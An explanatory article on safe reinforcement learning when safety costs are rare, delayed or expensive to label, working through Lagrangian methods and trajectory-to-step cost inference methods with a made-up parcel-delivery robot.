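# Safe reinforcement learning when safety costs are rarely seen, seen late or expensive to measure

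## What does a safe learner need to be told, and why is that often unavailable?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some kind of harm below a limit, after training and preferably during it. Most methods assume that the agent receives a number measuring this harm after every action. In a simulator it does, because a programmer wrote the rule that computes the number. Outside simulators, the number may arrive rarely, late, or only after someone has paid for it, and a line of research now deals with these cases.

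The example throughout is a small wheeled robot that carries parcels along city pavements. A person at the delivery company watches its trips and rates them for safety. The robot and its numbers are invented.

### The constrained decision problem

At each step the robot is in a state $s$ (its position, its speed, the people around it) and takes an action $a$ (steer, accelerate, brake). Its policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The full sequence of states and actions on a trip from depot to doorstep is a trajectory. Each step earns a reward $r(s,a)$, which here favours fast delivery. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward.

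The obvious way to add safety is to subtract a fixed penalty for every dangerous act. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons against it. A designer cannot work out before training which penalty produces which level of safety; too small a penalty leaves the agent reckless, and too large a one may stop it learning anything. And a fixed penalty, even one that ends in safe behaviour, makes no demand on behaviour along the way. They proposed that the field standardise on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. A CMDP keeps the reward and adds a separate cost $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $d$:

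$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 1, and values below 1 make later steps count for less. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 on every step in which it crowds a pedestrian and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is 1, and the company sets $d$ at 1. The robot may then crowd pedestrians for an average of at most one step per ride. Individual rides may exceed this limit because the constraint applies only to the average. Some hazards need a stricter rule that holds at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention torque limits on a robot arm, where a single breach can ruin the hardware.

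### A price on unsafe steps

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, explains it with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. In mathematical terms the fine is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, and the method folds the constraint into one objective:

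$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The policy moves to increase this quantity and the multiplier moves to decrease it. One round of training goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of trajectories and records the reward and the cost of every step.
2. The algorithm fits a reward critic and a cost critic. The cost critic $Q_C(s,a)$, as *OSIL* (2026) defines it, is the expected long-term cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The algorithm can learn it from the relation $Q_C(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s',a')]$, where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action.
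3. The policy shifts towards actions with a high value of $A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)$. Each $A$ is an advantage, the amount by which an action raises future reward or future cost relative to the policy's average action in that state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes only a small change to the code of standard algorithms.
4. The multiplier moves by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big)$, with $\alpha$ a small step size. It rises while the cost is over the threshold and falls while there is slack.

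Suppose the delivery robot can take two routes. The fast one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 3, and the slow one has a reward of 7 and a cost of 1. When the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1, the fast route scores $10-3=7$ and the slow one $7-1=6$, so the robot takes the fast route and exceeds the cost threshold of 1. With $\alpha=0.5$, the multiplier then rises to $1+0.5\times(3-1)=2$. The fast route now scores 4 and the slow one 5, so the robot switches to the slow route. Its cost equals the threshold, so the multiplier stays at 2.

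In practice, the cost and the multiplier may not settle, even when every cost is visible. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed both oscillating throughout a run, a quarter of a cycle apart. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it keeps rising after the cost has begun to fall and is still high when the policy has become overly cautious. They damped the oscillations by making the multiplier also respond to the current violation and its trend.

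This procedure uses the cost signal in two places. The multiplier update in step 4 needs only the total cost of each ride, but the cost critic in step 2 is usually trained on a cost for each state and action, which is harder to supply.

### Rare, late and expensive costs

A cost signal is sparse when almost all of it is zero. A reasonably careful robot may drive for days without touching anybody, so it has to learn about collisions from the few on record. Some papers use "sparse" to describe rare labels rather than rare accidents. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, study recorded data in which each unsafe trajectory has a cost label only at its last step, so adding more accidents to the data would still leave any earlier risky steps unlabelled.

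Late feedback causes a different problem. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) considers an evaluator who accepts or rejects a whole drive once it is over. A rejection shows that the drive broke the limit, but not when or through which manoeuvre. Intermediate checks only narrow down the time of the breach. If the drive was still acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40, the breach happened somewhere in steps 21 to 40.

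Safety costs can also be expensive to measure. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out that a cost function for driving has to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and that computing it in a high-fidelity simulator can be prohibitively expensive. They instead have a human or automatic evaluator judge selected behaviour between rounds of training. Human evaluation is also expensive. If the delivery robot's ride has 1,000 steps and the rater spends three seconds on each, rating one ride takes fifty minutes.

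These problems tend to occur together, and easing one often worsens another. A single label for a whole ride takes little effort to collect, but it arrives only after the ride ends. Chirra and colleagues divide trajectories into segments and ask for a label on each. Shorter segments make it easier to find the unsafe step but require more labels.

Writing the safety rule down would be simpler, but Low and colleagues describe why this often isn't possible. For example, a car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but the same deviation is acceptable at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so neither a fixed cost nor a fixed threshold fits. Their method therefore assumes that the agent sees neither the cost $c$ nor the threshold $d$. Chirra and colleagues assume that $d$ is known and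 $c$ is not, which is a noticeably easier problem.

In 2019, Ray and colleagues responded to a related objection, that constraints merely move the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward function to the cost function. They replied that the techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can also learn costs. They also conjectured that a learned cost would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. Their reply is sound, but a cost learned this way depends on the judgements people can provide.

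### How much each kind of feedback reveals

The table lists several forms of safety feedback that evaluators can give, ordered by how much they reveal about a 1,000-step ride. The last column is a rough calculation for illustration, which assumes that each step independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsafe and that the evaluator makes no mistakes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

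| Feedback | What the rater provides | What stays unknown | Bits per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric cost per step | A margin of safety for each step | Little, apart from noise | More than 11 |
| Binary label per step | Safe or unsafe for each step | How close each step came to the limit | About 11 |
| Stop-feedback | A halt at the first unsafe step | Which earlier steps led there; everything after the halt | About 7 |
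| Label per segment | Safe or unsafe for each stretch of 100 steps | Which steps in an unsafe stretch were to blame | About 4.5 |
| Label per trajectory | Safe or unsafe for the whole ride | Where in the ride the trouble lay | Just under 1 |
| Comparison | Which of two rides was safer | Whether either ride was acceptable | At most 1, for two rides |

When violations are rare, a thousand labels carry only about eleven bits of information, because nearly all of them confirm what anybody would have guessed. Stop-feedback captures more than half of that with one intervention, but the supervisor has to watch the whole ride in case it is needed. Comparisons come last because a constraint sets a threshold, and ranking two rides does not show whether either is above or below it. They are still the usual kind of feedback for training language models. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement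 Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes comparisons as a very limited form of feedback and sorts the alternatives along nine dimensions. For example, the owner of a household robot might demonstrate a task or comment on what the robot just did.

The order in the table depends on how often things go wrong, because a label is informative only if it could have been different. In the driving tasks that Chirra and colleagues used, a freshly initialised policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe, and no cost function could have been learned from those labels. They therefore shortened the segments to a single step. They did the same in tasks with small obstacles, which the agent touches only for a moment. They list this need for per-step labels in the hardest environments among their method's limitations.

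### Why a yes or no generalises less well than a number

People are not good at giving numerical feedback, even if it would reveal more. Chirra and colleagues cite earlier work in which humans gave less consistent feedback when they had to use numbers, and they consider binary judgements more intuitive. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) also choose binary labels for this reason in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, and they acknowledge the drawbacks.

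They illustrate it with a halfspace safety rule, in which a straight boundary separates safe cases from unsafe ones. In one dimension the boundary is a single point. Suppose speed alone determines whether the delivery robot may pass a pedestrian. The rater has marked passes at 0.5 and 1 metre per second safe, and passes at 3 and 3.5 unsafe. Every boundary between 1 and 3 fits these labels. That interval is the region of disagreement, the set of cases that rules consistent with the labels classify differently. More labels at the speeds already tried would not shrink it.

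Suppose the rater instead gives a noisy margin of safety, positive for safe, and the designer assumes that the margin falls linearly with speed. The four ratings are 1.4, 1.1, −0.9 and −1.6. The best-fitting line crosses zero at 2 metres per second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.7 to 2.3. This narrows the uncertain range from 2 metres per second to about 0.6, even though no observation falls inside it. The designer can extrapolate in this way because a numeric rating measures how far a case lies from the boundary. Bennett and colleagues stress that numeric observations keep their advantage over binary ones even though, in their work, only the numeric observations contain noise.

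However, this advantage depends heavily on the straight-line fit. If crowding becomes dangerous suddenly above some speed, the fitted crossing may be wrong, in which case the narrow interval around it will be misleading. With binary labels, the agent has to collect evidence near the boundary itself. This is slower, and the boundary is also where a robot among pedestrians makes mistakes. Bennett and colleagues built an algorithm, SABRE, that seeks out the region of disagreement while following only policies it can already certify as safe.

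### Three yardsticks

How good a method is in this setting depends on its final reward, the number of training violations and the number of labels it uses. Final reward counts only for policies that stay within the safety threshold. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks its constraint below every agent that meets it. Without a rule like this, the reckless robot would rank first. No single measure is enough, since a robot that never leaves the depot commits no violations and needs no labels, but does no useful work.

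Safety violations during training need their own measure because a policy that ends up safe may have been unsafe while it was being learned. Ray and colleagues record the average cost per step over the whole of training, as well as the final policy's reward and cost. In 18 environments, with the true cost visible at every step, they compared a standard algorithm, PPO, with a Lagrangian version of it. At the end of training, the Lagrangian agents earned 24 per cent of plain PPO's reward, and their cost above the threshold was 2.6 per cent of plain PPO's. Their average cost over the whole run, however, was 24.5 per cent of plain PPO's. The two cost figures are not quite comparable, because the first counts only cost above the threshold and the second counts all of it. Still, evaluating only the finished agents would have missed most of the unsafe steps.

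Ray and colleagues did not need to count labels, because the simulator supplied every cost. Bennett and colleagues do count them, and report that SABRE requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered in a small simulated test. Such counts are hard to compare across papers, because a verdict on a whole trajectory and a verdict on one step each count as one label but take a rater very different amounts of time. The labels also often come from a program rather than a person. Chirra and colleagues generated their feedback with a script that read the simulator's true cost, and Gelo and colleagues used an automated evaluator too. Low and colleagues ran a small study with human feedback, but their main benchmarks also derive the labels from a hidden cost. A low label count in these experiments is evidence that an algorithm needs few labels, but only indirect evidence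 that a person could supply them with tolerable effort.

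## Why do standard methods fail when costs are rare or late?

In the Lagrangian method, the multiplier needs only total costs, while the cost critic needs the cost of each step. Plentiful totals can fail to make up for a poor critic, even though the penalty keeps rising while the agent breaks its limit. A very small example shows why.

### A price on a predicted cost of zero

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains teams of agents mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that also predicts cost. The policy learns from the predicted costs, while the multiplier responds to the total cost of real episodes. The paper's example is a one-step problem with two actions and a threshold of 0.

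| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cost model predicts 0 for the unsafe action because its training data contained no example of the harm. The agent picks the action with the larger reward minus the multiplier $\lambda$ times predicted cost. The safe action scores $0-\lambda\cdot 0=0$ and the unsafe one $1-\lambda\cdot 0=1$, so the agent takes the unsafe action whatever the value of $\lambda$. The real cost is 1, and every update adds $\alpha$ to $\lambda$. With $\alpha=0.1$, a thousand violations raise $\lambda$ by 100 without changing the policy.

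Real cost totals can set the size of the penalty, but the cost model determines which actions receive it. If the model had predicted 0.01 for the unsafe action, the agent would have switched once the multiplier passed 100, after about a thousand violations. A growing multiplier can therefore correct for a model that underestimates every cost by the same factor, but slowly. Shmueli and Shperberg's algorithm avoids this delay because it rescales the cost advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which cancels any common factor. Rescaling doesn't help when the model predicts the same cost for both actions.

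The example assumes that the cost model is fixed. An agent that keeps taking the unsafe action also collects examples of it, and retraining the model on step-by-step costs would soon correct the error. The error persists when the feedback is one total for a long trajectory, which doesn't identify the harmful step, or when there are too few harmful examples to affect the fit. Losses are sparse in Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft battles, but they did not measure how often their cost model predicts the steps on which a unit dies.

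There is still good reason to set the multiplier from real costs. Predicted cost was lower than real cost in 17 of 18 runs, and about a third lower in the two settings with a reported percentage. A multiplier based on predictions would have penalized costs too lightly.

### How much a clean record proves

When harm is rare, a data set may contain no example of it. Suppose the delivery robot hits a pedestrian on one ride in 1,000, independently each time. The probability that 1,000 rides contain no collision is $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$, so more than a third of data sets of that size would give a cost model no basis for predicting anything but zero.

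The same arithmetic applies to checking a finished policy. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is at most one in 1,000, the company needs $n$ collision-free rides, where $0.999^n\le 0.05$, or about 3,000. Reviewing them takes 100 hours if a rater can skim each recording in two minutes, and 2,500 hours if the rater goes step by step, at fifty minutes per ride. If the sample includes one collision, the company needs about 4,700 rides in total.

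A robot that only just meets the standard has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 rides without a collision, so it will nearly always fail this test. To pass nine times in ten, it needs a true rate of about one collision in 28,000 rides. The result also applies only to the policy that made those rides. Training changes the policy after every batch, so the evidence is out of date almost as soon as the rater has produced it.

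### Multiplier updates that mostly go the wrong way

Each multiplier update has to rely on a far smaller sample. Suppose the limit is 0.001 collisions per ride, the policy's true rate is 0.002 and each batch contains 100 rides. The policy is at twice its limit, so the multiplier should rise. But 82 per cent of batches contain no collision, and the multiplier falls slightly after each of them. After a batch with one collision, the estimated rate is 0.01 and the multiplier rises nine times as far as it falls after a batch with none. The average update is correct, but about four in five updates go in the wrong direction. A policy at half the limit still has a collision in about 5 per cent of its batches, and the multiplier jumps after each of those. A batch needs roughly 2,000 rides before the standard error of the estimated rate is as small as the 0.001 excess that the update is meant to correct.

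A smaller step size $\alpha$ averages over more batches but makes the multiplier respond more slowly. Shmueli and Shperberg update from one episode at a time with a very small step. After 100,000 interactions on each of five StarCraft maps, their multiplier had reached only 0.025 to 0.54, below the value of 1 at which cost and reward carry equal weight in their update. They then tried several rules on a battle with eight units on each side and a limit of zero losses. The cost is the number of units lost, plus the number of survivors if any enemies remain.

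| Rule for the multiplier | Mean cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 (cost ignored) | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned from predicted cost | 2.49 | 95% |
| Learned from real cost | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

With the multiplier at 5, the agents avoided combat until time ran out, so they incurred the full cost. None of the rules met the cost limit. With three runs per rule, the gap between the two learned rules is about the size of the variation between runs, but the failure at 5 is clear. On a simulated running robot that incurs a cost on every step above a speed limit, a fixed multiplier of 1 met a tight cost limit in all six runs. This fits the view that dense costs are easier to control, though the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

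Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the instability to the Lagrangian itself. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is 0 when the mean cost is below the threshold and the largest permitted value when it is above, even if the cost is known perfectly. If collisions are rare, an algorithm that used this multiplier would switch between no penalty and the maximum depending on whether the latest batch contained a collision. Yu and colleagues add terms that make the multiplier change continuously with cost and let the penalty start before the mean cost exceeds the threshold. However, they compute the multiplier from the current batch, and their formula gives 0 for any batch with no recorded cost. In one of their two benchmarks the thresholds are 5 and 50 per episode, so costs are common there. The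 method looks much less suited to a problem with one collision in a thousand rides.

### Why the cost critic predicts zero before a failure

Suppose now that the evaluator labels only the last step of each ride, with 1 if the robot hit somebody and 0 if it did not. The cost critic can spread this cost backwards, because the value of each step includes the discounted value of the next, but in practice very little of it reaches steps much earlier in the ride.

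Suppose a critic trains on one failed ride, replayed from start to finish with $\gamma=1$, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. After three passes, the critic's value is 0.271 at the last step, 0.028 at the step before and 0.001 at the one before that. Every earlier step is still at exactly 0, including the ones where the robot should have started braking. More passes would help, but successful rides dilute the signal. If one ride in 100 fails and each has 1,000 steps, only one target in 100,000 differs from zero at the start of training. A neural network that predicts zero everywhere already has a mean squared error of 0.00001, so further training can reduce the error very little. Discounting shrinks the values further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.37 and one 500 steps ahead by 0.007.

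Some of these small values are correct. If one close pass in fifty ends in contact, the expected cost of a close pass is only 0.02. But an estimate can easily be wrong by more than that, and the policy depends on differences in estimated cost between actions. If the critic predicts zero cost for both braking and accelerating, no multiplier will make the agent brake, as in the one-step example. The critic does predict a cost at the last step, but by then braking may be too late.

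Gelo and colleagues plotted what such a critic learns from recorded highway driving. When trained on terminal labels, the critic assigned nearly all the cost to the unsafe end state and almost none to states already dangerously close to another vehicle. When they spread each label over the earlier steps, as the next section explains, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. They report roughly fivefold lower violation rates across driving and a robot-arm task. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because they evaluated each method using its policy with the fewest violations. They also prove that both kinds of label define the same optimal policy, so the problem lies in estimating the cost, not in the constraint.

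Sparse costs cause trouble even when the agent observes the cost at every step. In the simulated navigation tasks of *SB-TRPO* (2025), the agent receives a cost of 1 only when it touches a hazard, so most updates contain little information about near misses. The paper gives this as a reason why perfect safety is harder to reach in these tasks. Neither this paper nor the work by Gelo and colleagues varies only how often violations occur, so neither cleanly measures how fast performance degrades as harm becomes rarer.

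One way to work around a poor critic is to rely less on its predictions of future cost. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* that methods based on these predictions enforce the cost limit poorly when the predictions are inaccurate. They add the cost incurred so far to the state and penalise the agent once that total exceeds the limit. This makes sense when costs arrive at every step. If the only cost label arrives at the end of an episode, the total stays at 0 until then and the agent gets no warning.

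### Late verdicts and late harm

Delays can affect either the label or the harm itself. With a delayed label, the harm happens immediately but is reported later. For example, a robot clips a cyclist at noon, and the company receives the complaint the next morning. A faster evaluator would fix this problem, but it would not help with a delayed effect, where the harm itself happens later. For example, the robot leaves a parcel on a dropped kerb and drives on, and ten minutes later a wheelchair user has to go round the parcel into the traffic.

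If a delayed label records when the incident happened, the algorithm can attach it to the right step, but it keeps acting without that correction until the label arrives. In the earlier example of the robot's two routes (reward 10 and cost 3 for the fast one, 7 and 1 for the slow one), the robot switched to the slow route after one batch and the multiplier settled at 2. If each label instead arrives six batches late, the robot takes the fast route for seven batches before it gets any correction. It then switches, but six more labels for the fast route have yet to arrive, and each adds 1 to the multiplier, bringing it to 8. The slow route now scores $7-8=-1$, and the robot does better by staying in the depot. The delay therefore causes too many violations at first and too much caution later, even though every label is accurate.

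Theory suggests that this kind of delay slows learning but doesn't prevent it. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) studies bandits, which are repeated choices among $K$ actions with no changing state. It cites a typical loss, relative to the best single action, of order $\sqrt{TK+D\log K}$ over $T$ rounds, where $D$ is the delay summed over all rounds. Ignoring constants, the loss for two actions and 10,000 rounds is about 141 with no delay. If all feedback arrives 100 rounds late, it is about 844, or six times as much, but the average loss per round still shrinks as the number of rounds grows. *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) similarly splits the loss for problems with changing states into a part from learning and a part that grows with the delays.

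Labels with unreliable timing are worse, because the algorithm assigns the cost to the wrong steps. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained an agent in a maze with simulated human approval and disapproval. Adding this feedback directly to the reward sped up learning when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was randomly delayed by zero, one or two steps. The feedback was about progress, not safety, but safety costs would be misattributed in the same way. In Gelo and colleagues' driving data, moving the stop label by up to 15 steps in either direction also affected violation rates more when the method used the raw terminal label than when it spread the cost across steps.

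Human supervisors intervene late even when they try to be prompt. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had experts take control of a simulated vehicle when it made mistakes. Some did not react in time, and others waited to see whether the vehicle would recover. The longer the delay, the more steps might contain the mistake, and many of those steps are harmless. A late takeover is also a less useful demonstration, because an expert who takes control just before the vehicle hits a tree shows how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues found that late interventions taught the policy less overall than prompt ones.

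When harm appears long after the action that caused it, even instant and accurate labels mark the wrong moment. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that costs in a CMDP accumulate over time, so delayed harm is still counted. But the agent has to connect the harm to its cause, and its penalties may fade before it does. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) describes penalties that rise after harm and decay while none appears. If a penalty decays by 5 per cent per step, only 8 per cent of it is left after 50 steps without harm. If harm also takes 50 steps to appear, the agent can then resume the harmful act for another 50 steps before any new cost arrives. In Hiremath's simulations of content spreading through a network, a second exposure after a quiet period reached 98 per cent of the first one's peak, even though the policy had access to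 a record of past harm. However, the test freezes the policy between exposures, which makes a repeat likely by design.

The cost critic also has trouble if the state does not record what caused the harm. Suppose the robot leaves its parcel on the kerb at half its stops, one such parcel in ten leads to an incident, and the state describes only the robot's present surroundings. Once the robot has driven off, the state is the same whether or not it blocked the kerb, and the expected future cost from there averages 0.05. A critic that builds its estimate from the next state therefore assigns 0.05 to both choices, although their true expected costs differ by 0.1. Adding recent history to the state would fix this. So would fitting the critic to the total cost observed after each choice, though that estimate is noisier. Neither fix helps if a wheelchair user reaches the blocked kerb after the ride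 has ended, because the ride's total does not include that harm.

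## How can one verdict on a whole trajectory become a cost for each step?

Suppose the rater watches a 1,000-step delivery ride and rejects it. The verdict covers the whole ride, but the cost critic needs a number for each step. One rejected ride doesn't show which steps were at fault, but many rated rides provide evidence, because a manoeuvre that is common in rejected rides and rare in accepted ones is probably to blame.

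Chirra and colleagues turned this idea into Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which classifies each step as safe or unsafe. TraCeS, by Low and colleagues, estimates the probability that a ride has stayed within its limit so far and places a cost wherever that probability drops. Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), by Gelo and colleagues, forecasts the final verdict as the ride unfolds and places a cost wherever the forecast worsens. RLSF and TraCeS keep collecting new rides and labels while the policy trains, whereas RCI is limited to a fixed set of recordings.

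### A product of a thousand probabilities

In RLSF, the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be as short as one step or as long as a whole ride. Let $p(s,a)$ be the cost model's estimate of the probability that a step is safe. The probability that a segment of $n$ steps is safe is then

$$P=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(s_t,a_t)$$

The natural way to train the model is maximum likelihood, which adjusts $p$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A segment labeled safe adds $-\log P$ to the loss, and one labeled unsafe adds $-\log(1-P)$.

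This loss fails on long segments. If the model gives every step of a 1,000-step ride a 0.99 chance of being safe, then $P=0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$. If the rater rejected that ride, the loss is also about 0.00004, so the model learns almost nothing from the rejection, even though it rates every step as safe. If accepted rides then push every $p$ very close to 1, $P$ approaches 1, and the loss for a rejected ride and its gradient become huge. When Chirra and colleagues took a few training steps on this loss with whole-trajectory labels, the gradients either vanished or exploded.

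Their solution is to replace $1-\prod p$ in the loss for unsafe segments with $\prod(1-p)$:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\sum_t\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

The original term is the probability that at least one step is unsafe, and the replacement is the probability that every step is. In practice, this means copying each segment's label onto all its steps and training an ordinary classifier on them. Many of the copied labels are wrong. If the robot crowds a pedestrian at only one step of a rejected ride, the other 999 steps are also labeled unsafe.

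The classifier can still learn, because harmless steps also occur in accepted rides. For any state and action, the best estimate is the share of its appearances that come from safe segments:

$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 when $p^*$ is below one half and 0 otherwise. If waiting at a kerb appears 80 times in accepted rides and 20 times in rejected ones, $p^*$ is 0.8 and the cost is 0. If crowding a pedestrian appears only in rejected rides, $p^*$ is 0 and the cost is 1. Driving down a market street may be harmless in itself, but if it appears 5 times in accepted rides and 15 in rejected ones, $p^*$ is 0.25 and the cost is also 1. With correct labels and enough data, the learned cost can be too high but not too low.

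Chirra and colleagues also prove that the new loss is never smaller than the original, so a low new loss guarantees a low original loss. This guarantee is of little use for long segments. Suppose a rejected ride has one unsafe step, and the model correctly gives that step a 0.01 probability of being safe and the other 999 steps a probability of 0.99. The original loss is close to zero, but the new loss is about 4,600. The counting argument is a better reason to expect RLSF to work, but it depends on the mix of rides. If the rater rejects three rides in four, a manoeuvre that is equally common in good and bad rides has a $p^*$ of 0.25 and is assigned a cost of 1. This is why the driving tasks, where early policies were very unsafe, needed step-level labels.

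The assumption that one bad step makes the whole trajectory bad is standard in multiple-instance learning, where each label applies to a bag of examples. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses multiple-instance learning to learn a cost for each state and action from recorded trajectories that show risky behaviour. The agent learns by imitation and uses this cost to avoid that behaviour, so it needs neither a reward nor a cost label for each step.

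### The probability of no violation so far

TraCeS uses a different kind of label. The evaluator judges whether a ride has stayed within its limit up to some step $t$. Low and colleagues assume that nothing the agent does later can undo a violation, so the probability $P_t$ of no violation so far can never rise. They write it as a product of one factor per step:

$$P_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}f_k,\qquad f_k=\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}},\qquad 0\le f_k\le 1$$

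where $P_0=1$. A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation. A factor well below 1 marks a sharp drop.

A recurrent neural network computes the factors by processing the ride one step at a time. It keeps a short numerical summary of what has happened and compares the summaries before and after step $k$ to produce $\log f_k$. These logarithms sum to $\log P_t$, which training fits to the labels by maximum likelihood.

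This is much the same product that RLSF had to avoid. Low and colleagues stabilise it by summing logarithms and keeping each $\log f_k$ at or above −7. Labelling several points along a ride, as they usually do, probably also helps. With a factor of 0.99 at every step, $P_t$ is still 0.82 after 20 steps. The factors also depend on the history of the ride. Once a violation has clearly happened, later steps can have factors near 1, whereas in RLSF the same state and action always have the same cost.

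A CMDP adds costs up, so TraCeS turns the product into a sum by taking negative logarithms:

$$\tilde c_t=-\log f_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde c_t=-\log P_T$$

The designer chooses the share $q$ of rides that must be acceptable. (Low and colleagues call this share $d$, but $q$ avoids confusion with the cost threshold.) The threshold on the surrogate cost is then $-\log q$, which is 0.105 for $q=0.9$, the value in the main experiments. Any standard constrained algorithm can then train the policy, and nobody has to know the true cost or its threshold.

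The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's summary of the ride, because the same step can be acceptable in one ride and a violation in another. For example, if the robot may crowd a pedestrian only once per ride, a close pass is a violation if the robot has already made one.

### Paying for a worse forecast

RCI adapts a technique for delayed rewards from *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018). *RUDDER* proves that when a critic learns each value from the next one, the number of updates it needs can grow exponentially with the delay. The paper's alternative, return decomposition, trains a sequence model to predict an episode's total reward and credits each step with its contribution to the prediction. Ideally, each step's new reward already includes its expected consequences, so the expected reward from later steps is zero and the critic only has to average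 immediate rewards.

Gelo and colleagues do the same with costs. Let $C$ be 1 if a supervisor halted the ride and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat C_t$ be the model's forecast of $C$ after step $t$, with $\hat C_0=0$. The cost of each step is the change in the forecast, and the last step also absorbs whatever error remains:

$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad \tilde c_T=\hat C_T-\hat C_{T-1}+(C-\hat C_T)$$

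Adding up these step costs cancels every intermediate forecast and leaves exactly $C$. Suppose the robot turns into a crowded market and the forecast rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The turn has a cost of 0.6, even though the robot has not touched anybody. If the robot backs out and the forecast falls again, that step has a negative cost.

This helps only if the forecast rises before the harm. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a problem they call explaining away. If the final state reveals the outcome, the model can make its prediction without using anything earlier, and the actions that caused the outcome get no credit. RCI's recordings seem prone to this, because they end at the unsafe step, when the robot is already too close to somebody. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out that taking differences requires a model that predicts the final total at every step, but the loss that Gelo and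 colleagues specify scores only the forecast for the complete ride. However, predicted cost rose gradually on the highway data, as described earlier, which suggests that the trained model did learn some early signs.

### One short ride through RCI and TraCeS

Take a four-step ride that ends in a violation, and suppose that both models give violation probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Step | Violation probability | RCI cost | Probability of no violation | TraCeS factor | TraCeS cost |
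|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| Total | | 1 | | | 2.303 |

The last RCI cost is the forecast's rise of 0.2 plus a correction of 0.1, because the final forecast was 0.9 and the true label was 1. RCI and TraCeS both assign no cost to step 2. RCI puts most of the cost on step 3, where the probability of a violation rose most. TraCeS gives steps 3 and 4 the same cost because each cut the probability of no violation to a third of its previous value. For training, RLSF would mark all four steps unsafe.

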